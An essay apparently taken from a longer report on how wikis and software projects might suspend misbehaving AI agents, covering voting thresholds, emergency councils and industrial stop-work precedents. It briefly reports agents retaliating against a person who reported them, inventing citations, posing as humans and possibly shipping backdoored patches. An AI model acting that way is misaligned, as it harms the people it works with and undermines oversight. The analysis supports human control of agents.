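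Suspending an agent may harm its operator and people who have never heard of the operator. WP Engine's customers had no part in the trademark dispute, but they could not update their sites. Suppose a volunteer runs an agent that installs security fixes for 200 small projects on a code-hosting site. If an administrator blocks the agent because of an old argument with the volunteer, all 200 projects stop getting fixes, and many of their maintainers may not notice for weeks. Sometimes an agent and a person share an account, as apparently happened at Fedora with nathan95. Suspending the agent then also suspends the person, so the project's obligations to its contributors apply.

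Blocking an agent can also be a way to hurt a rival, because agents make enough mistakes to provide an excuse. For example, two companies' agents might both submit patches to a volunteer project where one of the maintainers works for the second company. If the first company's agent has submitted 300 patches, six of them faulty, and the second company's agent has submitted 100, four of them faulty, the maintainer could block the first agent for having submitted the most faulty patches, even though its error rate is 2% and the other agent's is 4%. A project can make this harder by publishing the same figures for every agent and leaving the decision to a maintainer who works for neither company. It would still have to watch for false reports from rivals who can't block agents themselves, and it can't stop an AI company from banning the operator's account.

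Secrecy is harder to justify for agents than for people. FESCo's file was full of personal matters, but the case against an agent usually consists of edits, patches and messages that are already public. An administrator can link to the forty bad citations. The name of whoever reported the agent should still be kept private, since an agent may retaliate, as one did against Scott Shambaugh. A project may also want to hide how it detects agents that pretend to be people. Neither concern justifies withholding the whole case from the operator.

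The argument about haste changes the most when it is applied to agents. AdamW was surely right that a packager with a ten-year record could have kept the status for another week while FESCo prepared its case. An agent that makes an edit every ten seconds would make about 60,000 edits in that week. A project will often have to suspend an agent first and give its reasons immediately afterwards. It should send those reasons where the operator will see them, because a notice on the blocked account's own page may reach only the agent. When nobody knows who the operator is, that page may be the best place available.

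Suspending an agent raises a slightly different question about how far administrators' authority extends. A wiki's administrators can clearly block an agent from the wiki, but it is less clear that they may also block the operator's personal account, block the operator's other agents that have done nothing wrong, or press other sites to do the same. Each step might be sensible if the operator is behind the damage, but each needs its own evidence.

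Mistakes like Haught's are at least as easy to make with agents, since one operator may run dozens under a single parent account. An administrator who removes the parent account suspends all of them and may have to restore their permissions one by one. Schneeman proposes that platforms show administrators the full effect of a change before they confirm it. A preview would have shown Haught that four people were about to lose all their access, and it would show an administrator trying to suspend one agent that thirty others would be suspended too.

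## How many people should have to agree?

Requiring more votes to suspend an agent prevents some wrongful suspensions but delays the others that go ahead, including justified ones. Economists have studied similar tradeoffs since the 1960s, usually with taxpayers or company managers in mind.

### Two costs of a voting rule

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked which voting rule a sensible person would choose before knowing what decisions a group would face. Requiring more people to agree makes the group less likely to decide something that hurts that person, and requiring everyone to agree prevents it, because the person can refuse. But each additional person also adds to the time and effort needed to reach agreement. The best rule minimizes the expected harm plus the time and effort.

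In one of their examples, any resident of a town can order street repairs, and all the taxpayers share the bill. Residents order too many repairs because each pays only a small part of the cost. Similarly, a wiki administrator who can suspend an agent without anyone else's agreement gets rid of a nuisance, but a mistaken suspension harms the operator and the editors who relied on the agent.

Buchanan and Tullock expected the effort of reaching agreement to rise steeply near unanimity. If any three of twelve holders can suspend an agent, two who want to suspend it can turn to someone else when a third makes unreasonable demands, but if all twelve must agree, each can hold out for a favor. For example, a maintainer whose employer sells agents might refuse to suspend a harmful agent until the other holders approved the employer's agents.

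They found nothing special about a simple majority. They thought a group should use different rules for different decisions, with near-unanimity for any that could take away people's property. By that reasoning, a project might let one holder pause a link checker but require most holders to agree before banning a company and all its agents.

The argument needs some adjustment for suspensions. Unanimity protects the operator completely, but it does nothing for the people an agent is harming while the holders fail to agree. The argument also assumes that people can't predict which side of a decision they will be on. If three of a project's five holders run agents and the other two never would, all five can predict it fairly well. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that their analysis has little relevance where a group has lasting camps and one dominates.

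### One vote, all votes and the rules in between

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organizations by the mistakes their structures produce. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead as soon as one member approves it, while in a "hierarchy" every level has to approve it. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees, in which a project goes ahead if at least k of the n members approve. The members all want the same thing but sometimes misjudge a project.

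The same mathematics works if the "project" is a suspension. When each holder independently votes to suspend an agent with probability p, the chance that at least k of n holders do so is:

h(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n. A project needs to calculate the formula once for good agents, where p should be small, and once for bad agents, where p should be large.

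Suppose five holders review every reported agent. Each votes to suspend a good agent 5% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time. They reply independently after an average of four hours, and their reply times follow an exponential distribution, so a holder who has not yet replied will take another four hours on average, however long they have already taken. The first of the five replies therefore arrives after an average of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 hours. The second takes another 4 ÷ 4 = 1 hour on average, because four holders are left, and the third another 4 ÷ 3 hours. The delay in the table is the time until the k-th reply.

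| Votes needed (k) | Chance of stopping a good agent | Chance of stopping a bad agent | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 99.97% | 0.8 hours |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.3% | 1.8 hours |
| 3 | 0.12% | 94.2% | 3.1 hours |
| 4 | 0.003% | 73.7% | 5.1 hours |
| 5 | under 0.0001% | 32.8% | 9.1 hours |

Requiring a second vote to suspend an agent is well worth the extra hour it takes. It prevents nine-tenths of the wrongful suspensions and lets through fewer than one more bad agent in a hundred. Requiring a fifth vote is a very poor choice, because the group then misses two in three bad agents, even though each holder alone would recognize four in five.

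### The most suspicious holder decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why wrongful suspensions are more likely when more people can each suspend an agent alone, because the person who most overestimates the case for acting decides for everyone. If each of N people independently makes the mistake of favoring suspension with probability p, the chance that at least one of them suspends the agent is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When each person is wrong 5% of the time, the wrongful suspension rate is 22.6% with five people and 64% with 20.

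Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It requires neither malice nor a general tendency to overestimate. One of their examples is the release of rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

The unilateralist's curse also applies to lifting a suspension. In the example, each holder wrongly believes a bad agent to be harmless 20% of the time. If any of the five can lift a suspension alone, the most trusting holder decides the outcome, and the chance that at least one would release a bad agent is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If any holder can also suspend the agent alone, its status depends on who acted last. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even reversible actions can lead to a wasteful struggle between people who disagree.

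When suspension requires all five votes, any one holder can veto it, so the group fails to stop a bad agent 67% of the time. The figure is the same as before because the most trusting of the five decides in both cases. A project therefore has to set the number of votes for suspension and restoration separately. Requiring unanimity to restore an agent would leave 22.6% of good agents suspended.

Holders can reduce the curse without a vote by asking themselves what it would mean if nobody else agreed. Suppose one reported agent in ten is bad. A holder who thinks an agent is bad has a 64% chance of being right based on that judgment alone. If the other four holders have also examined the agent and would leave it running, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The chance that the agent is bad is 21% if two of the five think so, and 95% if three do.

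Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone who can act alone should demand stronger evidence as the number of others who could act grows. But someone with the authority to suspend an agent should not assume that silence from the other holders means they disagree, since they may be asleep.

Another remedy is to let one person decide. Bostrom and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a rule that only the tallest member of the group may act. This removes the curse because the group no longer follows its most extreme member, but the decision then depends entirely on the tallest person's judgment. Buchanan and Tullock also distinguish a rule that lets anyone act from one that gives the power to a particular person. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, they note that a single decision maker would be the best arrangement if only the effort of deciding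 mattered.

"Unilateral suspension" can therefore mean two different things. If any of the five holders may act, the project stops 22.6% of good agents and nearly all bad ones, and takes 0.8 hours. If only one named holder may act, it stops 5% of good agents and 80% of bad ones, and takes four hours.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support them, since much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They answer that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that the curse could have been useful in the past because other pressures made people too reluctant to act. A blog post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds its reply on their concession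 about history.

That last point matters for agents because, in 340 of the AI incidents Perez studied, somebody could have stopped the system but nobody did. If holders are that hesitant, letting any one of them suspend an agent may bring the group closer to the right number of suspensions. The 5% and 80% in the example are based on the assumption that holders vote to suspend whenever they think it is warranted.

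### What a mistake has to cost

The best number of votes depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a bad agent does one unit of harm an hour, or 48 units in all if nobody ever stops it, and one reported agent in ten is bad. The average cost per reported agent is then:

Cost = 0.9 × W × c + 0.1 × [S × T + (1 − S) × 48]

W is the chance of stopping a good agent, S the chance of stopping a bad one, T the delay in hours, and c the harm from one wrongful suspension. With two votes and c = 10, the expected harm from wrongful suspensions is 0.9 × 0.0226 × 10 = 0.20 units. The expected harm from bad agents is 0.1 × (0.9933 × 1.8 + 0.0067 × 48) = 0.21 units, for a total of 0.41.

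| Votes needed | c = 0.5 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.18** | 2.12 | 20.44 |
| 2 | 0.22 | **0.41** | 2.24 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.58 | **0.68** |
| 4 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 3.53 |

The lowest figure in each column is in bold. The link-checking agent might belong in the first column, and the one that installs security fixes for 200 projects in the last.

One vote is best if a wrongful suspension does less than about 0.7 units of harm, which is roughly what a bad agent does in 40 minutes. Two votes are best from 0.7 to about 19 units, and three from 19 to about 1,050. The ranges for two and three votes are wide, so a project needs only a rough idea of how much harm a wrongful suspension does. Giving the authority to a single named holder would result in 1.30, 1.73 and 5.78 units of harm in the three columns. That is better than letting any of the five act alone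 if mistakes are very harmful, but worse than the best voting rule in every column.

The delays in the example are a little too short because they treat every reply as a vote for suspension, and some may be votes against it. Counting only the votes in favor raises the delays to 1.1, 2.6 and 4.6 hours for one, two and three votes. The same rules are still best in all three columns.

In the first column, one vote is best only because the bad agent does harm during the extra hour a second vote would take. Sah and Stiglitz's condition for the best k accounts for the two kinds of mistake but not for delay. Applied to these five holders, it would give k = 2 even when c = 0.5, because a second vote prevents so many wrongful suspensions.

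The quality of the reports matters too. Sah and Stiglitz proved that a committee should require more votes when more of the projects it reviews are bad. The equivalent here is a larger share of reports about harmless agents. If half of the reported agents were harmful instead of a tenth, requiring a second vote would be worthwhile only if a wrongful suspension did more than 6.4 units of harm, and a third only if it did more than 169. An organization that screens out frivolous reports can therefore require fewer votes.

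It can also appoint more holders. Sah and Stiglitz showed that the best k rises as the committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. If this project had ten holders and required three votes, it would stop 1.2% of good agents and 99.99% of bad ones in an average of 1.3 hours. That beats two votes out of five on all three measures. But ten volunteers would have to review each report instead of five, and an attacker would have ten accounts to try to steal.

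### Holders who talk to one another

These figures assume that the holders judge independently. Suppose instead that misleading evidence, such as a forged log, leads every holder to vote to suspend 2% of good agents, while each holder's overall error rate is still 5%. Requiring three votes would then suspend 2.0% of good agents instead of 0.12%, and requiring all five would still suspend at least 2%. If four holders always copy whoever votes first, the group makes the same decisions as that person would alone, however many votes the rule requires.

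Discussion can also improve a group's decisions. One holder may have checked the citations, while another knows that the operator announced a test that morning. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that people who pool their information and act on their best joint estimate do better than people who judge alone. The danger is that holders will share their verdicts without the evidence. A project could ask each holder to record a provisional view before reading the others' views and discussing the case.

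But talking takes time. Sah and Stiglitz left this out of their main model, but they worked out how quickly it adds up. If each of five holders needs ten minutes to explain what they know, a joint call takes 50 minutes. If they talk only in pairs, the explanations take 200 minutes in total.

Having holders review a report in turn is slower but takes less work. If each holder starts only after the previous one has voted for suspension, three votes take an average of 12 hours, compared with 3.1 hours when all the holders start at once. But when all five must approve in turn, the average report needs only 1.3 reviews, instead of the five a committee always needs, because the first holder rejects most of the complaints about good agents. A project short of volunteers might have holders review minor complaints in turn, and ask everyone at once when an agent is doing damage.

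Holders may also take less care when they know that others will check. Sah and Stiglitz treat each person's error rate as fixed, but acknowledge that it can depend on how the organization works. If knowing that two more votes were needed made every holder careless, and each was wrong about good agents 15% of the time, requiring three votes out of five would stop 2.7% of good agents. That is more than would be stopped by requiring only two votes from careful holders.

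### Nine of twelve at Arbitrum

Several blockchain organizations have written rules of this kind and leave a public record when they use them. Arbitrum is a network for payments and programs that runs on top of Ethereum. Holders of its token, ARB, govern it by voting. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, changing the network's software normally takes at least 42 days. In an emergency, a Security Council of 12 elected members can change it with no delay if nine of them approve.

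The constitution permits this only in "a true security emergency" and requires the council to publish a full report afterwards. Any four members can block an action by refusing to sign. The constitution recommends that no more than three members come from the same organization, so that no single organization has a veto.

With the error rates and reply times in the earlier example, requiring nine votes out of twelve would take 5.1 hours and miss about a fifth of the bad cases, but would almost never produce a wrongful suspension. That is reasonable for the power to rewrite software that holds other people's money, where a mistake or a few stolen keys could be disastrous, but it would make little sense for blocking a wiki bot. The council's routine changes once needed only seven signatures, and an audit by ChainSecurity covers the proposal to raise this to nine. According to the proposal's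 text on the voting site Tally, the change was meant to meet a standard set by L2BEAT, which rates such networks.

The council used its emergency power in April 2026, after an attacker took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, another blockchain project. Some of the money, 30,766 ether (Ethereum's currency), was at an address on Arbitrum. In its report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council explains that it briefly added a function to the software that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum. The function let the council send a transaction as if it were the attacker. The council moved the ether to a frozen address this way, then restored the original software.

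The council must have frozen the ETH late on April 20, two days after the theft. The report dates the freeze to 11:26 p.m. Eastern time on April 21, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. that day. MetaTrader's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* quotes council member Griff Green on the "countless hours of debates" over technical, practical, ethical and political questions. The article adds that the council worked with the authorities before acting.

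The freeze saved about a quarter of the stolen money, and most people who replied to the report supported it, but several were uneasy about the power the council had shown. Robby Greenfield, who called the result "unambiguously good", pointed out that the council could impersonate any address in this way, not only a thief's, and asked what would stop it from doing so for other purposes. Another participant objected that there were no published criteria for using the power. A third worried about the network's neutrality, since the council had moved somebody's money without their consent.

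One supporter replied that the council had acted within a narrow scope. Its action in April was narrow, but its authority covers "any software upgrade". The constitution instead limits when the council can use that authority, and the only example it gives is a flaw that could seriously compromise an Arbitrum chain. The Kelp theft began in a bridge (a program that moves assets between blockchains), so a person could approve of the freeze and still doubt that the rule allowed it. Requiring nine signatures makes a rash decision unlikely, but it doesn't help the signers decide what counts as an emergency.

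The power to suspend could also be narrower. ENS, which runs a naming system on Ethereum, has an emergency council that can cancel malicious proposals but, according to ENS DAO's *Security Council*, cannot start or amend anything. The council's authority also expires after two years. A volunteer project could similarly let its holders block an agent's account but not edit the agent's code or post in its name.

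### Signatures and the rest of the delay

A council can collect nine signatures quickly. In May 2026 the Arbitrum council closed a flaw that could have stopped token holders from carrying out major decisions. The council's second report titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) gives the times. The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, notified the members at 00:24 British time on May 22. A transaction was ready to sign at 18:10 on May 24, and the members had signed and executed it by 18:50.

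Signing took at most 40 minutes out of more than 66 hours, or about 1%. The rest went on reviewing the problem and preparing the fix, and the report doesn't give separate times for the two. There was also little need to hurry, because any attack would have had to wait in a seven-day queue, where the council could have stopped it. The members may also be easier to reach than most volunteers, because under the guidelines in *Security Council Members* they should be spread across time zones, stay reachable in an emergency and take part in drills.

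A single holder with a ready-made tool can still act much faster. In October 2026 thieves stole $6.43 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Tether and Circle, companies that each issue a digital currency tied to the dollar, blocked balances of their own currencies within an hour, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). On October 30 the Arbitrum council froze 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB by the same method as in April, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). That was worth about $30 million, roughly 1% of the total frozen by Tether, Circle and the council. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the council had to alter the network's software while the companies only had to add addresses to a list.

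Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, argues that the second freeze raised fresh questions about who controls changes to the network. Council members also face legal risk. When Binance asked for the money back, it offered to cover claims against them without limit, as reported in 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). People who fear a lawsuit may refuse to sign, and each extra required signature means finding one more person willing to take that risk.

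Releasing the money is much slower than freezing it, because the council leaves release to a token-holder vote. In the Kelp case, 90.96% of the votes in a first, non-binding ballot favored release, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). By then, people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea had obtained an order restricting the transfer. A judge later let the binding vote proceed but kept the restriction on the money, according to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. Meanwhile, a participant in the forum debate *[Constitutional] AIP* noted that users of Aave, a lending service caught up in the theft, were still paying interest on their loans.

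Binance expected its request to take about 49 days. The vote reached its quorum in early December, with 160.6 million ARB in favor and 150 million required, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). The slow procedure makes it hard for a few people to give the money to the wrong claimant. But if the council had frozen an innocent person's address, the owner would have faced the same wait.

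## Can one person suspend first and the group review afterwards?

One person can suspend an agent immediately, but the suspension expires after a fixed time unless a group confirms it. This limits how long one person's mistake can last without a vote.

In the earlier example of five holders, waiting for a second vote prevented most wrongful suspensions but let a bad agent run for another hour. If the first vote instead stops the agent and the second only confirms the decision, the project makes the same lasting mistakes and stops bad agents an hour sooner. However, it also briefly suspends another 20.4% of the good agents that people report.

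Whether suspending first is worthwhile depends on how much harm a brief mistaken suspension does. If one reported agent in ten is bad and does one unit of harm an hour, stopping it an hour earlier prevents about 0.099 units of harm per report. Suspending first also causes extra brief suspensions of good agents in 0.9 × 20.4%, or about 18.3%, of reports. It is therefore better if each of these suspensions does less than 0.099 ÷ 0.183 = 0.54 units of harm, which a bad agent does in about 33 minutes. If confirmation takes three votes, the limit rises to the harm a bad agent does in about 65 minutes, because waiting for three votes would have given it longer to act.

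Letting one person suspend an agent before the group reviews the decision assumes that the reviewers will take part and will judge a suspended agent as they would a running one. Both assumptions are doubtful, but industries with dangerous machinery have long let one person stop a machine and left someone else to decide what to do next.

### Escalators and trains

Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator. On February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked button until a transit employee came, and McCluskey died ten days later.

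The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One quick response doesn't prove the campaign worked, since McCluskey's death had also been in the news. But the first case shows that people can have the authority and the means to stop a machine and still not think to do it.

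Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing the emergency stop buttons on its escalators, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. London fines people who stop an escalator when there is no emergency, and publicizes the penalty. Perez points out that it may be impossible to tell who pressed a button that anyone could reach. A wiki avoids this problem because its software records which administrator blocked an account.

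Trains are harder to stop safely. Britain's first law on the subject, in 1868, required railways to give passengers a way to communicate with the crew. By 1933 carriages had a handle for passengers to pull to stop the train, with a £5 penalty for improper use. On current trains, the alarm applies the brakes only if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can stop there or continue to the next platform.

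The main reason is that passengers can get off safely at a platform, whereas a train that stops in a tunnel may trap them with the danger and block the trains behind. The driver and controllers also know what is around the train, which a passenger who notices smoke in the carriage may not. Sending a message instead of stopping the train also limits the disruption from pranks. The operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

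An alarm of this kind depends on somebody answering it. In 2013, smoke filled a train carriage at Holland Park station in London. The passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Ten years later, around 100 passengers evacuated themselves from a train at Clapham Common. The alarms worked both times, but nobody told the passengers that their alarm had been received.

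A wiki reader who reports an agent for inventing citations may not know that it is also removing spam from thousands of other pages. The report should go to someone who can suspend the agent, and the reader should get a reply.

### Refineries and oil platforms

Cutting the power to a refinery can cause the explosion or leak that the shutdown was supposed to prevent, so the plant has to stop in a set order. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, the California Department of Industrial Relations published rules that let any employee, including a contractor's, recommend that the qualified operator in charge of a unit shut it down. The operator may order the shutdown without asking anyone else.

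The employer must document the recommendations as well as the shutdowns. An operator can still ignore a warning, but investigators can find it afterwards. Employees may also refuse a task that could reasonably kill or seriously injure someone, and they can report hazards anonymously. The employer has 30 days to answer a written report.

US offshore drilling rules go further. According to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, everyone on a facility has the authority and responsibility to stop work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental damage. Anyone who receives an order to stop must obey it immediately, and the person in charge of the work must ensure it stops safely.

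One person at each facility, who holds "ultimate work authority", decides when work resumes. The facility must name this person, and everyone must know who it is, even when the role changes hands. Work resumes when this person determines that there is no imminent danger or that it has passed, and the decision must be recorded in writing as soon as practicable. The rules also protect people from reprisals for stopping work, because an hour's delay may annoy their employer.

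Someone who shuts down a system may not know what else depends on it. In July 2013, a fire broke out on a locomotive attached to a parked oil train above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed. But its engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and the crew had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. A volunteer who suspends an unfamiliar agent should therefore tell someone who knows what the agent was doing.

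These rules are good precedents for letting one person act before others have agreed, but weaker ones for automatic lapse, because an offshore stop lasts until somebody lifts it. The US Clean Air Act is a closer precedent for automatic lapse. It lets the environmental regulator ask a court to stop dangerous pollution or, if there is no time for a lawsuit, issue its own order for up to 60 days. By contrast, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to do it.

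### When Wikipedia's administrators are the danger

A Wikipedia administrator can block accounts and delete pages, so an attacker who steals an administrator's password can do a lot of damage quickly. Removing an administrator's rights because of a disputed decision normally takes a long time. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers that handles the site's most serious disputes, has a much faster procedure for when someone appears to have hijacked the account or the administrator is deliberately and rapidly causing harm.

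The committee can then have the rights removed once three arbitrators agree and none objects. Stewards, volunteers who manage permissions across Wikipedia and its sister projects, can also remove them in an emergency. The removal is meant to protect the site while people investigate. Administrators normally get their rights back if they give a satisfactory explanation, and they can ask for a full hearing.

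Any Wikipedia administrator can block an agent alone, but removing an administrator's rights requires more agreement. This seems reasonable because the community chose the administrator, who may have years of work and a reputation at stake, and because the three people who must agree can do so quite quickly by email.

But the procedure relies on the administrator to explain what happened. An agent's operator may never do so, or may give an explanation that nobody can check, as happened at Fedora. If a project restored agents only after a satisfactory explanation, some harmless agents would stay suspended indefinitely.

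### The parts of a temporary suspension

A wiki could combine these precedents in a short written rule. The times and numbers below are only examples.

| Part | Possible rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An administrator may block one agent's account on this wiki | Punishing the operator or the operator's other agents |
| Maximum length | 72 hours | An emergency measure that becomes permanent |
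| Written reason | The administrator links to the harmful edits within an hour | Suspensions based on a grudge or a hunch |
| Public log | Anyone can see which agent is suspended, since when and why | Decisions on secret evidence |
| Automatic lapse | The block ends unless two of five reviewers confirm it | Operators waiting on people who have no reason to hurry |
| Renewal | Only new evidence justifies another suspension | A ban made up of short suspensions |
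| Good faith | No penalty for a mistake that looked reasonable at the time | Administrators who are afraid to act |
| Abuse | Reviewers can take away an administrator's power to suspend agents | Repeated or malicious misuse |

The maximum length of a suspension should give volunteers enough time to answer. Suppose each of the five reviewers takes 24 hours on average to reply, with the same pattern of replies as in the earlier example. At least two will have answered within 12 hours in 65% of cases, within 24 hours in 94%, and within 72 hours in nearly all. A 12-hour limit would release many agents that nobody had examined, while a two-week limit would mostly make innocent operators wait longer. The reviewers can also lift a suspension early.

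An agent may retaliate against the administrator who suspended it, so the log does not have to name that administrator publicly. The wiki could show the name only to the reviewers, so they can still notice if one administrator keeps suspending a rival's agents.

If administrators can be punished for abusing the power to suspend an agent, those acting in good faith may hesitate to use it. London's railway rules address this by punishing only people who use an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Someone who pulls an alarm after seeing what looks like smoke has reasonable cause, even if it turns out to be steam. A wiki could apply the same test and judge administrators by what they could see when they acted.

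Losing the power to suspend is probably a sufficient penalty for most abuse of it. Wikipedia's article on the Arbitration Committee describes a 2015 case in which the committee removed a volunteer's advanced permissions. The volunteer had improperly blocked an account, linked its edits to a senior British politician and leaked this to a newspaper. The politician denied owning the account, and the volunteer stood by the decision to block it.

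When the block lapses automatically after 72 hours, the wiki should let the agent edit again but should not release the edits that were waiting when the block began. Some will be out of date, and the agent may repeat work it had already finished.

### AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a related arrangement for agents that belong to different owners and trade with one another through programs on a blockchain. Software makes the first decision by comparing an agent's behavior with its usual pattern, using two independent scoring systems, and freezing the work if the difference is too large. The case then goes to an Override Panel of people, which can unfreeze the agent or penalize its owner. The panel can also order freezes itself.

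The panel needs a quorum of at least five, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Nobody with a stake in a participating agent may judge a case. Members rotate, and each puts up a deposit. A two-thirds majority of the panel, or four members out of five, can take that deposit away.

A freeze in AgentCity stops the suspect work even if the panel fails to act, whereas a temporary suspension would end. This protects the system when the panel is absent but leaves the owner of a wrongly frozen agent waiting. Ruan and Zhang put the rate of false alarms at 2.28%. If that applies to each task, 250 tasks would produce about six false alarms, and each would take at least five people to clear.

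Ruan and Zhang had not yet tested any of this when they published the design. They had run small pilots with five agents, and their main experiments were still in progress. The first would involve 200 agents over 200 rounds, with a session for voting on rules every 20 rounds. They predicted that the panel would act within two sessions of an alert about agents voting as a bloc. In this experiment, a program with fixed rules stands in for the panel, so the results may show whether the software sends cases to the right place, but not whether people would answer the alerts or examine them properly. Ruan and Zhang concede that the process becomes a "rubber stamp" if the panel's members do not act competently and in good faith.

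### Reviewers who approve everything

Human reviewers have a reason to confirm a suspension. If they release an agent and it does more damage, everyone will know who released it, but few people apart from its operator will notice if a harmless agent stays suspended.

Even mild deference to the first decision can undo much of the benefit of a review. Suppose an administrator has wrongly suspended an agent, and a fresh panel of three decides by majority whether to confirm the suspension. If each member independently makes the same mistake 5% of the time, the panel confirms 0.7% of these wrongful suspensions. If knowing that a colleague has already acted raises each member's error rate to 30%, the panel confirms 22%.

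It helps if suspensions lapse automatically, because the reviewers then have to act to keep the agent suspended. The administrator who ordered the suspension should present the evidence but not vote. The wiki could also publish how often its reviewers confirm suspensions. If they confirm every suspension for a year, the administrators may have made no mistakes, but somebody should recheck a few of the cases.

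Reviewers sometimes overrule a decision that has already taken effect, as the Fedora Council did with FESCo's. A separate body probably found this easier than FESCo's own members would have. The packager also benefited greatly from getting the rights back before the Council finished its long investigation.

### Short suspensions that add up to a ban

Ten administrators who each suspend an agent for 72 hours in turn can keep it off a wiki for 30 days without a vote. They may not be coordinating, since each might think the last suspension ended too soon.

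The US government did something similar after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, but a federal court blocked the order because the department had treated every rig as equally dangerous. The department withdrew it and issued a second order with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the judge had blocked only the first order and had not barred the department from issuing another. Meanwhile, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

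A wiki should therefore apply its rule to the agent and the evidence, regardless of which administrator acts or what the new suspension is called. New evidence could be something the agent did after it returned or an earlier act that the reviewers had not seen, but not the same forty bad citations. The wiki could also limit an agent's temporary suspensions to a total of seven days in any month, after which only a group could suspend it.

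If the reviewers release a bad agent by mistake, the wiki's administrators have to wait until it does something else wrong before they can suspend it again. One more bad citation is worth accepting to protect other operators from endless suspensions. But one more faulty security patch could do serious harm, so the reviewers of agents that write patches should be able to reopen a case without new evidence.

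### When nobody turns up

Volunteers have limited time, and reviewing an agent's edits is dull work. According to a 2017 study cited in Wikipedia's article on the Arbitration Committee, time constraints affected the committee's decisions much more than those of conventional courts, while the arbitrators' nationality, experience and dislike of conflict made little difference. Arbitrators choose to stand for election, so a page where administrators ask someone to check an agent may attract even less attention.

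If each of the five reviewers ignores half of all requests, fewer than two will respond in 19% of cases, and those suspensions will lapse without a proper review. Asking ten reviewers reduces this to 1% but makes it more likely that two will wrongly confirm a suspension, so the wiki might then require a majority of those who reply. More reviewers will not help much if they are all away at the same time, for example at a conference or on a holiday.

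The project also has to decide what happens if too few people respond. London's Metropolitan Railway defaulted to caution. Under its 1898 rules, a driver who ran over a small explosive charge on the rails had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. US regulators also defaulted to caution when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. Their order had no end date, and they lifted it in November 2020, once they had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly.

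Letting the suspension lapse automatically would have been reckless for an aircraft with a deadly design flaw. It would be equally unwise for an agent that can install software on 200 projects' servers, if there is good evidence that its patches contain a backdoor. A wiki or code-hosting site could keep such an agent suspended until somebody reviews the case, and send it to a wider group if nobody does so within a day.

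Most agents on a wiki are less dangerous than that, and their mistakes are easy to reverse. The wiki could let a suspended agent return after 72 hours with fewer permissions until two reviewers have examined the case. A link-checking agent, for example, could suggest repairs on a talk page, and editors could make the ones they found useful.

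## Who should hear the appeal and decide whether the agent returns?

If a project suspended an agent by mistake, the agent needs no repair, and the project owes its operator a correction. If the suspension was justified, somebody has to show that the agent will not do the same damage again before it returns. Reviewers who confuse the two cases may demand proof of a repair from an innocent operator, or readmit a dangerous agent because its operator apologized. Social media companies have the most experience with correcting mistaken suspensions, and aviation regulators have the most experience in deciding when a repaired machine may go back into service.

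### From the first flag to an outside body

A large platform can pass a case through five stages:

1. Software flags a post or an account, and often acts on it immediately.
2. A reviewer looks at the cases that the software passes on.
3. Specialist staff advise on the difficult ones.
4. The user appeals, and the platform looks at its decision again.
5. The user takes the case to a body outside the platform.

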